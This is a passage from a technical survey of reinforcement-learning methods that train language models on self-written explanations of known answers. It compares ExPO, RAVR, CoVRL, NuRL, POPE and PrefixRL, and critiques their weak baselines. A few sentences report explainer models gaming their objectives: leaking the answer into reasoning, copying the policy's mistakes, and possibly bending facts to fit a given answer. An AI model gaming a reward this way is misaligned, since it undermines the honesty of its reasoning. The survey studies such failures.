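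At level 5, ExP-GRPO solved 23% of the problems within four attempts, while the starting model solved 9% within 128 attempts. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the trained model solved at least 185 problems that the starting model missed in all 128 attempts. The studies of pass@k had found that reinforcement learning alone seldom produces gains like this. The result would make self-explanations one of the clearest ways to extend what a model can do without outside solutions.

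Expert chains also raised plain GRPO's score, from 2% to 12% at level 5 and from 39% to 65% at level 4. Zhou and colleagues' table suggests that expert demonstrations are useful, though less so than self-explanations. However, they write in their abstract that such demonstrations "are often ineffective" in this kind of training.

### The starting models scored too low

Alibaba, which develops Qwen, reported that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 65.9% of MATH problems with one attempt per problem. In Zhou and colleagues' setup, the same model solved only about 56% with 128 attempts per problem (the last row of the table, weighted by the number of problems at each level). More attempts can only raise the share solved, so this difference is far too large to be chance.

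The published score also implies a minimum accuracy on hard problems. It corresponds to 3,295 of the 5,000 test problems. Even if the model solved all 2,462 problems at levels 1 to 3, it must have solved at least 833 of the 2,538 problems at levels 4 and 5, or 33%, on the first attempt. In Zhou and colleagues' setup, it solved 25% of them in 128 attempts.

The level-5 row looks odd even by itself, because the starting model's pass@k rose from 4% at 64 attempts to 9% at 128. Doubling the number of attempts can at most double the expected pass@k, since the second half of the attempts is no better than the first and solves some of the same problems. Rounding and luck could explain the rise, but only if nearly all of the problems the model solved had success rates well below 1%. A problem with a success rate of 1% has a 47% chance of being solved within 64 attempts and 72% within 128, which is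 far from double. But a model that solves a third or more of the hard problems at the first attempt should often solve many level-5 problems.

The setup could have produced such low scores. Zhou and colleagues used what they call the simplest prompt, which asked the model to think step by step and specified an answer format. A program then compared the answers. If the model often used a different format, correct answers would have counted as wrong. A tight limit on solution length, which Yang found to distort such comparisons, would also lower scores, especially at level 5, where solutions are longest.

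The same problem appears in Zhou and colleagues' tests of six models on MATH. The table's first column of numbers gives the score that Alibaba or Meta, the developer of Llama, published for the starting model with one attempt per problem. The other columns give Zhou and colleagues' results after training. They don't say how many attempts per problem these results allow, but the figures for Qwen2.5 3B match the pass@4 results by difficulty.

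| | Starting model, published | Plain GRPO | GRPO with expert chains | ExP-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.6 | 28.3 | 35.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 55.2 | 32.5 | 38.8 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.0 | 44.4 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65.9 | 50.3 | 61.9 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.5 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 63.9 | 64.9 | 70.9 |

For the four smaller models, plain GRPO ended below the starting model's published score. ExP-GRPO had its largest leads over plain GRPO on these models, from 12 to 18 points. On the two largest models, where plain GRPO beat the published score, ExP-GRPO led by only 5 and 7 points. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, even ExP-GRPO ended 10 points below the published score.

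The DPO results have the same problem. The best ExP-DPO run with Qwen2.5 3B reached 60.4% on MATH, less than the published 65.9%.

The meaning of pass@4 in these experiments is also unclear. Zhou and colleagues write that they ran the evaluation "for 4 passes", which could mean they averaged over four attempts. If so, ExP-GRPO's 68.7% with Qwen2.5 3B would be a small improvement on the published 65.9%. If only one of the four attempts had to succeed, the trained model may be no better, and possibly worse, than the original model under its makers' evaluation conditions.

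The comparison between self-explanations and expert chains is more reliable than the comparison with the starting model, because both kinds of training presumably used the same prompt, checker and length limit. Self-explanations did better for all six models, but the reason is less certain. They can teach a model to write in a form that the checker accepts and to finish within the length limit, as well as how to solve the problem. Given the low baselines, it is more plausible that the models improved in format and length than that they learned to solve problems beyond their reach.

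Testing the starting and trained models with the makers' own prompts and a generous length limit would largely settle the question. If the level-5 gap remained, that would be strong evidence for ExPO. Most of the gap would disappear if training had mainly fixed how the model presents its answers.

### Does the advantage shrink with size?

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the six models that the method scales well. Its lead over plain GRPO in points is smallest for the two largest models, but these models also had fewer failures left to fix. ExP-GRPO removed 23% of plain GRPO's failures for Qwen2.5 7B, 19% for Llama 3.1 8B and 17% to 37% for the smaller models, so the share removed shows no clear trend with size.

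Zhou and colleagues also changed the training method with model size. They updated all the weights of the smaller models but used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for the two largest. LoRA limits how much training can change a model, so it might have kept the largest models from getting worse under plain GRPO, or from improving more under ExP-GRPO. Six models, split between full training and LoRA, are too few to predict what would happen with a much larger model.

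The lead over expert chains is 3.4 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 6.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, and between 4.7 and 10.7 for the smaller models. Zhou and colleagues also plotted the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter models during training, with the spread over three random seeds. ExP-GRPO stayed ahead of both alternatives on level-5 problems.

### What the comparisons don't separate

Self-explanations could work better than expert chains because they are more probable under the policy, because they are usually longer and more detailed, or because the same model wrote them. The experiments change all of these at once. To test the role of probability, one could have the model rewrite each expert solution in its own words, or compare explanations of equal length that differ in probability.

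The experiments also don't include a run with a supervised term on correct chains the model wrote without seeing the answer. Such a run would show whether seeing the answer matters, or whether any correct text in the model's own style would be enough. Phan and colleagues had found that correct chains written without the answer worked very well on GSM8K. The model would produce few of them on level-5 problems, but training on easier problems might still raise the level-5 score, particularly if much of the gain comes from learning to finish and format an answer.

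Half of the models in the ExP-GRPO table are Qwen2.5 models, which raises a further doubt. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided Qwen2.5 because earlier work had found that these models "can be sensitive to spurious reward signals". Their scores may change during reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to what the reward is meant to teach. ExP-GRPO also beat plain GRPO on the Llama models, by 7 to 15 points, which reduces this worry.

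### Related tests on harder problems

Wu and colleagues discuss ExPO but tested a different method, on 4,428 olympiad-level problems with a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on human solutions. To train a second copy, they gave the model part of the human solution as a hint on hard problems and had it write its own reasoning from the beginning. They fine-tuned the second copy on this reasoning and on correct reasoning the model had written without hints. They then trained both copies with reinforcement learning. The copy trained on human solutions did substantially worse, both before and after reinforcement learning. This supports Zhou and colleagues' view that a model learns more from reasoning in its own words. But the hints contained part of the solution, so the result doesn't show that a model can write equally useful reasoning from the answer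 alone.

Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, tested a case closer to the one ExPO is meant for. They collected 417 AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the six models in the ExP-GRPO table, had failed to solve in 32 attempts. GRPO on these problems lowered the model's pass@k on other competition problems. This confirms that plain reinforcement learning can harm a model when the training problems are too hard.

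Mendes and colleagues also had the model explain the known numerical answers, as in STaR, but fine-tuning it on these explanations did not help. They used only supervised fine-tuning, whereas Zhou and colleagues rely on reinforcement learning to correct imperfect explanations. The test problems were also much harder than most of MATH, and perhaps beyond the limit that Zhou and colleagues set for the method.

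## Late 2025: Training the model to explain answers

STaR and ExPO take whatever explanation the model writes when it sees the answer, and train the model to produce it from the question alone. They don't reward the model for explaining well. In 2025, four research groups began training models to explain well too. This can move a model towards the exact posterior when prompting falls short of it, but it is risky. When Phan and colleagues trained a guide in 2023, it learned to write nothing, or to copy the policy's mistakes and put the correct answer at the end.

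### A lower bound on the success rate

Let Q(c) be the probability that the explainer, which sees the question and the correct answer, writes chain c. The success rate μ is the sum of π(c | q)s(c) over all chains. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(c) turns this sum into an average over the explainer's chains. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

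$$\log\mu=\log\sum_c Q(c)\,\frac{\pi(c\mid q)\,s(c)}{Q(c)}\;\ge\;\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{\pi(c\mid q)\,s(c)}{Q(c)}=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim Q}[\log s(c)]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid q)\big)$$

Statisticians call the right-hand side the evidence lower bound. Because π(c | q)s(c) is μ times the posterior probability of c, the bound is less than log μ by the KL divergence from Q to the posterior. For a fixed policy, the best explainer is therefore the posterior.

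The first term rewards chains that make the correct answer likely, so the explainer can't get a high score with reasoning that doesn't lead to that answer. The KL term penalizes text that the policy would be unlikely to write from the question alone, which stops the explainer from merely restating the answer. The earlier example with chains A to D shows both effects. Chain A is the tempting mistake, B is muddled, C is sound, and D states the answer without an argument. The table assumes that A succeeds once in a million attempts rather than never, because the logarithm of zero is infinite.

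| What the explainer writes | Average log s(c) | KL divergence | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same as the policy without the answer | −12.6 | 0 | −12.6 |
| B and C equally often (the posterior) | −1.2 | 2.8 | −4.0 |
| Only C | −0.1 | 4.6 | −4.7 |
| C and D equally often | −0.1 | 12.0 | −12.0 |

The explainer that writes only the sound chain scores lower than the posterior, which writes the muddled chain half the time, because the bound measures closeness to the posterior rather than soundness. Repeated rounds of training can make up for this. If the policy learned to imitate the posterior perfectly, its success rate would rise from 1.8% to 50% after one round, 82% after two, and 89% after three.

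The KL term also trains the policy. When the explainer is fixed, reducing the divergence means raising the average of log π(c | q) over the explainer's chains, which is supervised fine-tuning on explanations. ExP-GRPO already had a similar term, but the lower bound adds a reason to change the explainer at the same time.

If Q is the policy without the answer, the KL term disappears and only the average of log s(c) remains. A method called JEPO uses this simpler bound, which the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) distinguishes from the general bound with a distribution conditioned on the answer. JEPO uses the known answer to score chains but never shows it to the model that writes them.

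*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to work with log μ. It shows that GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward also pulls the policy towards the exact posterior, but multiplies each question's pull by √(μ/(1 − μ)). This factor is 3 for a question the policy gets right 90% of the time and 0.1 for one it gets right 1% of the time. With log μ as the objective, the factor is 1 for every question.

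### A teacher rewarded for what its student understands

In June 2025, Cetin, Zhao and Tang arrived at nearly the same objective for practical reasons in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*. Developers often use a large reasoning model mainly to write solutions for smaller models to imitate. If solutions already exist, the large model doesn't have to solve the problems itself. So Cetin and colleagues gave a teacher model the question and a full solution, and trained it with GRPO to write the reasoning that connects them.

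To score an explanation, they feed it to a second model, the student, and record the probability the student gives to each token of the solution. The reward is

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{avg}\log\pi_S+\alpha\min\log\pi_S}_{\text{tokens of the solution}}\;-\;\lambda\Big(\underbrace{\mathrm{avg}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}+\alpha\max D_{\mathrm{KL}}}_{\text{tokens of the explanation}}\Big)$$

where π_S is the student, and α and λ are positive weights. At each token of the explanation, the divergence compares the teacher's prediction with that of the student, which sees only the question and the explanation so far. Zhou, Liu and colleagues later pointed out that the two halves correspond to the two terms of the lower bound.

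The minimum and maximum are there because one bad token can have little effect on an average. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 1 and the student gives it one in a million, the divergence there is 13.8 nats. In a 5,000-token explanation, this adds less than 0.003 to the average but up to 13.8α through the maximum.

The teacher and the student were both Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, and the training set had just under 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. Cetin and colleagues then fine-tuned new students on the teacher's explanations and compared them with students trained on Bespoke-Stratos, which contains cleaned-up reasoning by the far larger DeepSeek-R1 on the same problems. The test scores are averages over AIME 2024, 500 MATH problems and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.5%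 with the teacher's explanations and 46.6% with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For a 32-billion-parameter student, the scores were 73.2% and 71.5%.

The larger student's lead is doubtful. Its advantage on AIME is one problem out of 30, and the two 32-billion-parameter students scored 70.4% and 70.3% on five mathematics benchmarks when Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested them with more samples per question. The smaller student kept its lead, at 47.6% to 45.9%. Even a tie would be a good result for explanations by such a small teacher, but the teacher had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, because Cetin and colleagues fine-tuned it on Bespoke-Stratos before its reinforcement learning.

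The researchers also tested the reward separately. Before reinforcement learning, they had the teacher write 16 explanations for each problem, ranked these by reward, and trained 16 students, one on each rank. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations did better, with a correlation above 0.89. The top-ranked explanations produced 90% of the improvement that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did, and roughly two thirds of the improvement that the fully trained teacher did. Much of the benefit therefore came from choosing good explanations, and training the teacher to write them added the rest.

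In another test, the teacher explained solutions to a puzzle it had not trained on, where the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Students trained on these explanations outperformed a model trained on the puzzle by reinforcement learning. That model scored 50.8%, barely above the 49.2% of a student that had not trained on the puzzle. However, solving this puzzle consists almost entirely of finding the right combination, which the teacher was given in the solution.

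### RAVR: one model with two prompts

Lin and colleagues designed RAVR (Reference-Answer-guided Variational Reasoning) to need only a final answer, which can be a single word or an option letter, instead of a full solution. The same model serves as policy and explainer, with only the prompt changed, so no second model is needed.

The policy's prompt contains the question. The explainer's prompt adds the answer and asks for a "first-person think-aloud monologue" that reads as if the writer were meeting the problem for the first time. The monologue may include reflection and backtracking but must not mention or hint at the answer. Later experiments tested how well such instructions work. A model's private reasoning is full of detours, while an explanation for a reader is usually short and direct. The policy would therefore assign a tidy explanation a low probability because of its style alone,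 which would raise the KL term.

The explainer generates private reasoning before it writes the monologue. RAVR uses only the monologue as the chain c, and trains the policy to produce it as its own private reasoning when given the question alone.

In the pilot study behind the method, GPT-5 approved more than half of the explanations that Qwen3-1.7B wrote for 50 questions it had failed. The questions came from CrossThink-QA, a collection that covers science, economics and other subjects.

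Lin and colleagues print one of these cases in full. The question asks which of ten energy sources has the highest capacity factor, the share of its maximum output that a plant actually delivers. Without the answer, the model estimated 80–90% for hydroelectric plants and 50–60% for geothermal ones, and chose hydroelectric. When it was shown that the answer was geothermal, it estimated 40–60% for hydroelectric and 60–70% or more for geothermal. In its private thinking it wrote, "The reference answer is D: geothermal. But I need to figure out why."

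Lin and colleagues count the new estimates as more accurate. But both estimates moved in the direction the answer required, so the model may have adjusted its facts to fit. GPT-5 saw only the finished monologue, which wouldn't show such an adjustment. One could test for it by giving the model a wrong answer and checking whether it adjusts the numbers just as readily. A policy trained on the monologue would still learn that geothermal plants run at a high capacity, which is true, but it would learn this as a fact to remember rather than as a way of reasoning.

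### RAVR's reward and weighted KL term

RAVR scores an explanation by how much it improves on the policy's own reasoning:

$$R(c)=\max\Big(0,\;\log s(c)-\mathbb{E}_{c'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid q)}\big[\log s(c')\big]\Big)$$

For answers with several tokens, the method uses the average log-probability per token, so that long answers don't get lower scores just for being long. It also inserts "The answer is" before measuring the answer's probability, because a model rarely goes straight from reasoning to a bare answer.

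Suppose four answer-blind chains give the correct option probabilities of 40%, 10%, 10% and 1%. The average of their logarithms is −2.53, equivalent to a probability of 8%. An explanation that raises the probability to 80% gets a reward of log 0.8 + 2.53, or about 2.3, while one that leads to 5% gets no reward. One that leads to 10% gets 0.2, even though the four chains' average probability is 15%. Averaging logarithms gives a lower baseline than μ, so RAVR can reward a chain that is slightly worse than the policy's average, though ExPO didn't compare explanations with answer-blind chains at all.

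The reward also multiplies the KL term, so the policy learns only from explanations that do better than its own reasoning. This works if training treats R(c) as a fixed number in that product. Otherwise, the model could reduce the penalty by writing explanations that don't help. Meanwhile, RAVR keeps training the policy on its own answer-blind chains.

### RAVR's results

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on either CrossThink-QA or 5,000 problems from DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. They compared RAVR with GRPO, DAPO, VeriFree and RLPR. The last two reward chains written without seeing the answer, based on the probability of the correct answer. The mathematics columns are averages over four benchmarks, and all figures are percentages.

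| | General training: GPQA-Diamond | General training: mathematics | Mathematics training: GPQA-Diamond | Mathematics training: mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 21.46 | 37.08 | 21.46 | 37.08 |
| GRPO | 34.97 | 42.65 | 33.21 | 43.04 |
| DAPO | 35.35 | 41.13 | 34.84 | 43.87 |
| VeriFree | 28.60 | 40.59 | 30.30 | 41.53 |
| RLPR | 30.93 | 41.73 | 31.31 | 41.56 |
| RAVR | 40.91 | 42.92 | 34.60 | 45.00 |

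RAVR's largest lead was on GPQA-Diamond after general training, where it beat DAPO by 5.56 points, or 11 of the 198 questions. On 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broader test, it led GRPO by only 0.7 points after the same training. After mathematics training, it beat DAPO by 1.1 points on the mathematics average but scored slightly lower on AIME 2025. The starting model scored 21.46% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of every method's improvement there probably comes from finishing and formatting answers.

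These results are for a single small model. None of the competing methods gives the model the answer while it reasons, so the table can't show whether training the explainer works better than prompting it, as STaR and ExPO do.

RAVR with eight samples per question matched or beat GRPO with 24. It doesn't save two thirds of the computing, because it writes explanations in addition to answer-blind chains. The RAVR-trained model wrote "wait" less often and "therefore" more often than the GRPO-trained one. Lin and colleagues suggest that explanations tend to stop once they reach the answer, which teaches the model to hesitate less. *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* aims for this effect, using answer-guided chains to train shorter reasoning.

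Removing parts of the method showed which ones mattered:

- Without the reward for good explanations, RAVR did worse than GRPO on both datasets. The KL term then pulled the policy towards explanations of no particular quality.
- Without the comparison to the policy's own reasoning, training drifted towards the least bad explanations.
- Without the think-aloud instruction, training often became unstable.
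- Without training on answer-blind chains, results suffered, especially in mathematics.
- Without the reward weighting on the KL term, peak accuracy hardly changed but varied more.
- Without the KL term, the mathematics results even improved slightly.

The last finding fits the theory poorly, because the KL term is what transfers explanations to the policy. Without it, the model only practises explaining answers as a side task. Lin and colleagues think that in mathematics a bare numerical answer adds little beyond exposing errors, so the model reasons much the same way whether or not it sees the answer. If they are right, the gain in mathematics doesn't come mainly from imitating explanations.

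### Training the explainer on successful reasoning

A month before RAVR, Zhou, Liu and colleagues had found a problem with the lower bound. To raise the bound, the explainer writes chains and learns from their scores. This behaved unexpectedly in their pilot experiments, and they warn that such an explainer can take shortcuts such as leaking the answer into its reasoning. They instead minimize the forward KL divergence, which runs from the posterior to the explainer rather than from the explainer to the posterior.

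Both objectives have the same ideal solution, but the training is quite different. For the forward KL, the policy writes several chains from the question alone, and each chain gets a weight proportional to how often it leads to the correct answer. The explainer then learns to reproduce those chains with the answer in its prompt. It never trains on its own chains, so it is never rewarded for pasting in the answer. But a question the policy always fails provides no chains to learn from, so the explainer has to learn on easier questions and apply what it learns to the hard ones.

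This explainer is a separate model. After training, it writes K explanations per question, and the final policy learns from them with weights proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\pi(c\mid q)}{Q(c)}\right)^{1/|c|}s(c)$$

where |c| is the length of the chain in tokens. The exact theory has no exponent 1/|c|. Zhou, Liu and colleagues added it because a ratio of probabilities over thousands of tokens varies wildly from chain to chain. The exponent makes the weights stable but also takes away most of their force. If a 5,000-token explanation contains one token that is a million times less likely without the answer, the exact weight falls by a factor of a million, and theirs falls by 0.3%. Cetin and colleagues' maximum term guards against exactly this case.

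For each problem in Bespoke-Stratos, the researchers selected the best of eight explanations and added it to the training data alongside the original DeepSeek-R1 reasoning. Compared with training on the original reasoning alone, this raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 51.4% to 55.7% for Qwen3-4B-Base, from 58.5% to 62.8% for Qwen3-8B-Base, and from 70.3% to 72.0% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The combined data had twice as many reasoning chains, which could account for some of the gain.

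One comparison addresses that objection. When a model without access to the hint wrote the extra chains, the 4-billion-parameter model scored only 48.2%. That was 7.5 points lower than when the chain writer saw the hint, and also lower than with no extra chains. The explainer also worked on new problems. When it trained on about 15,700 problems and explained 1,000 others, a 7-billion-parameter policy learned about as much from its explanations as when the explainer had also trained on those 1,000.

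### Mixing the two distributions

*Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) raises a different objection to learning only from explanations. The KL term in the lower bound keeps the explainer away from chains the policy would rarely write, but it doesn't make the explainer cover everything the policy does write. For example, the explanations may never begin with the policy's most common mistake. The policy will still sometimes begin that way in use, but it will have had no practice in recovering.

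Their method, CoVRL, replaces the explainer in the lower bound with an equal mixture of the two distributions at every token:

$$p'(c_t)=\tfrac12\,\pi(c_t\mid c_{<t},q)+\tfrac12\,Q(c_t\mid c_{<t},q,a^*)$$

As in RAVR, one model serves as both the explainer and the policy. Sampling from the mixture would mean running the model with both prompts for every token, so CoVRL picks one of the two prompts at random for each chain. It corrects for this by weighting each token by its probability under the mixture divided by its probability under the prompt that produced it. If the explainer gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the policy gives it 0.001, the mixture gives it 0.4005. The token's weight is about 0.5 if the explainer produced it and about 400 if the policy did, so training has to cap large weights. The correction is approximate because the earlier tokens of the chain also came from one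 prompt rather than the mixture.

The reward is the log-probability of the correct answer after the chain, compared with the batch average. The explainer's prompt puts the answer before the reasoning and contains no instruction to hide anything.

Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on non-mathematical questions and retrained several other methods with the same settings. These are the averages over nine benchmarks, six of them mathematical:

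| Method | Sees the answer while reasoning in training | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | – | 37.8% |
| JEPO | No | 46.5% |
| VeriFree | No | 47.1% |
| RAVR | Yes | 47.8% |
| RLPR | No | 47.9% |
| CoVRL | Half the time | 50.2% |

RAVR no longer leads RLPR in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Its earlier lead was three points in mathematics, for the smaller model trained on mathematics. The new comparison may not be a fair test of RAVR. Wen and colleagues' gradient for RAVR applies the reward to the policy's probability of the explanation, while Lin and colleagues apply it to the explainer's probability. Wen and colleagues also limited training responses to 2,048 tokens, compared with 8,192 in Lin and colleagues' experiments. CoVRL beat JEPO by 3.7 points. JEPO is the closest match to a version of CoVRL that doesn't use the answer, because it has the same kind of reward.

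CoVRL did best when it used the two prompts equally often. Using the explainer's prompt 90% of the time worked better than using it 10% of the time, which also made the chains shorter. Weakening the KL term did more harm than changing the mixture of prompts. When the term had a tenth of its usual weight, the two distributions diverged and the average fell to 27.4%, ten points below the untrained model. RAVR's mathematics runs had omitted the KL term without doing worse, so its importance seems to depend heavily on the rest of the method.

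CoVRL improved three other base models with 8 to 14 billion parameters by 5 to 14 points. The gains were smaller for models that already had extensive reasoning training, at 4.0 points for Qwen3-8B and 0.9 for Qwen3-14B, and each of these models lost more than 3 points on one of the mathematics benchmarks. Each training step took 19% longer than with GRPO.

Wen and colleagues also had three language models grade the reasoning on 100 MMLU-Pro questions before and after training. On a five-point scale, the rating GPT-5.2 gave for logical validity rose from 2.73 to 2.83, and the other two graders' ratings also rose slightly. The comparison didn't include a model trained without the answer, so the improvement could come from reinforcement learning in general.

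### Which methods need a full solution

RAVR and CoVRL use only the final answer. Cetin and colleagues' teacher needs a full solution, both in its prompt and to compute its reward. In theory, Zhou, Liu and colleagues' method needs only an answer, but their experiments used much more. In the example they print, the question is which shape is an equiangular parallelogram. The correct answer is the letter A, but the "hint" is a complete argument that defines all five candidate shapes and rules out four. Both their explainer and their initial policy had also trained on Bespoke-Stratos.

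An explainer given a full solution only has to fill in the thinking behind the method, while one given a bare answer has to find the method itself. The 7.5-point benefit of the hint is therefore evidence for expanding known solutions into longer reasoning, an easier task than explaining a bare answer. The two methods that used bare answers, CoVRL and RAVR, had smaller leads over their best answer-blind competitors. CoVRL led by 2.3 points, and RAVR led by 1.1 points in mathematics and 5.6 on GPQA-Diamond.

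## 2025 and 2026: Hints and expert solutions as alternatives to the bare answer

Zhou and colleagues note that a model could also write good positive samples if its prompt contained a hint or part of an expert's solution instead of the bare answer. Other groups have tried both and have found new uses for complete expert solutions.

STaR and ExPO delete the answer from the prompt before training, but the hint methods described here usually leave the hint in. The policy then learns from text it would write given that prompt, but it practises an easier task than the one it will face. Training this way works only if the skill carries over to questions without a hint.

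### Hints that the model derives from the answer

*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced NuRL, a method that needs only the final answer. Before training, the model receives each question with its answer and explains why the answer is correct. It then condenses the explanation into a hint, which should name the knowledge the problem requires without giving the answer or any steps. For the earlier problem about a shop's prices, the hint might be that successive percentage changes multiply.

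During training, the policy first attempts each question eight times without help. If all eight attempts fail, NuRL adds the hint and samples a new group, with seven attempts given the hint and one without it. If the whole new group succeeded, every advantage would again be zero, and including the unhinted attempt makes that less likely. When some of the hinted attempts succeed, the unhinted one will nearly always fail, so the policy learns what to do on that question almost entirely from attempts made with the hint.

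NuRL averaged 37.5% with Llama 3.2 3B across six benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning, compared with 35.9% for GRPO. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, NuRL averaged 80.1% and GRPO 79.3%. These gains are small, but NuRL made 16 attempts at a question only when the first eight failed, whereas GRPO always made 16. When o4-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI, wrote the hints, the scores rose to 39.3% and 80.7%, so the models' own hints provided roughly half the gain that o4-mini's did.

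The timing of the hints mattered more. On 500 MATH problems, Llama scored 58.0% when it received hints only after GRPO had stopped improving, and only on questions where every attempt had failed. It scored 53.1% when every question came with a hint, below the 56.9% from GRPO without hints. It scored 56.1% when it received hints from the start of training, but only after failures.

Chen and colleagues also varied how much the help revealed. General hints worked best, followed by the first quarter of a solution that the model had written after seeing the answer. Full explanations of the answer did worse, and many of them revealed that the writer already knew it. These explanations replaced failed attempts in the group, so that test closely resembles ExP-GRPO. Putting the answer in the prompt worked worst, because the policy learned to copy it. This last result doesn't apply directly to STaR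 or ExPO, which remove the answer before training.

NuRL also raised Llama's pass@1024 on GPQA from 63.6% to 69.7%, which Chen and colleagues interpret as extending what the model can do. But even random guessing among four options would get nearly every question right at least once in 1,024 attempts, so the increase may only mean that the model's answers became more varied. On MATH, where guessing is much harder, the untrained model already solved 96.4% of problems within 1,024 attempts, and neither NuRL nor GRPO improved on this. The better evidence is that the share of Qwen's training problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 66% to 70% under NuRL but stayed near 66% under GRPO.

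Some methods adjust the hint to the model being trained. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) uses five levels of hints for a vision-language model, from a concept to a complete solution, and trains with the lowest level at which the model succeeds. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints from the question, a failed attempt by the current policy and a reference solution. This second model gets a higher reward when success with the hint is likely to carry over to attempts without the hint.

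### Starting from part of a solution

StepHint, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives the policy more specific help by showing it the first steps of a correct reference solution and letting it continue. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) found that StepHint worked best when it revealed the first 25% of the steps, but that the decisive idea often comes later. Its method, PieceHint, reveals the steps that matter most, wherever they occur. With the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, data and computing budget, PieceHint averaged 62.6 over six benchmarks and StepHint averaged 58.8.

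Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, focused on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they tried openings of different lengths from a human solution and kept the shortest one from which the model succeeded at least once. They then ran GRPO on an equal mixture of problems with and without these openings. The policy never trains on the text of the opening. The table gives percentages for attempts without help. HMMT is a competition that the models did not train on.

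| Training | Hard training problems, pass@1 | Hard training problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 |
| SFT on full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| SFT on human openings, continued by the model | 5.1 | 24.5 | 30.1 |

Plain GRPO learned many of these problems, so correct solutions to many of them must have been rare rather than impossible. Part of POPE's lead on the hard problems also comes from problems whose solutions it had partly seen, so its seven-point lead on HMMT is more impressive.

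The last row is the closest to STaR, because the model wrote the continuations with help and then learned to produce the whole text from the question alone. This worked much less well than leaving the same openings in the prompt. The two methods also differ in that one uses supervised fine-tuning and the other uses reinforcement learning, but running reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning solved virtually no more hard problems than GRPO alone.

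Openings helped most when the training set also contained easy problems. Adding 1,000 easy problems cut GRPO's pass@1 on hard problems from 13.6% to 2.2%, because the model learned mainly from problems that already earned rewards. With the openings, pass@1 on the hard problems was 14.0%.

### How the ability carries over

Practice with an opening doesn't obviously help a model solve problems without one. Suppose again that a problem requires ten choices and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, so it succeeds unaided about 6 times in a million. Given the first eight choices, it succeeds 9% of the time, and about half of all groups of eight attempts contain a success. Training might then raise its accuracy on each of the last two choices to 90%. Without the opening, the model would now succeed about 5 times in 100,000, nine times as often as before but still far too rarely to learn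 from. It also has to get better at reaching the point where the opening ended.

One way is to give the model openings of several lengths. Once it can finish from the eighth choice, it succeeds often enough from the sixth to learn the sixth and seventh, and so on back to the beginning. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, proved that in the worst case the number of attempts this needs grows polynomially with the length of the solution, whereas with ordinary reinforcement learning it grows exponentially.

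POPE uses only one opening per problem, so Qu and colleagues offer another explanation. Reasoning models often restate what they have read, check it and go back to earlier steps. When the prompt includes an opening, the policy therefore writes its own version of the expert's ideas and is rewarded for it, which makes it more likely to produce those ideas without the opening. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or paraphrasing any of the opening. With this instruction, the model solved more problems when given openings but fewer without them. This supports their explanation well, because an instruction that simply made training worse should have lowered both scores.

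Setlur and colleagues found that the ability carried over to problems without openings even when they trained only on problems with them. This is possible because the model uses the same parameters for both, so a training step on one kind of problem also changes its output on the other. These side effects make up the term T₂, which Zhou and colleagues had argued was negligible.

Their method, PrefixRL, also doesn't need an expert. It takes openings from correct solutions that the model itself found through extensive sampling. Apart from details of the sampling, these solutions come from the exact posterior, so the experiment compares two uses of nearly ideal answer-conditioned text. For comparison, one run fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same training reward with half the computing, including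 the sampling. When the training problems were given without openings, its final accuracy was more than three times as high. With only one solution per problem, the fine-tuned model tended to memorize, and its attempts became less varied. More solutions per problem might narrow the gap, but finding them would take more computing.

### Adding a stronger model's solutions to the group

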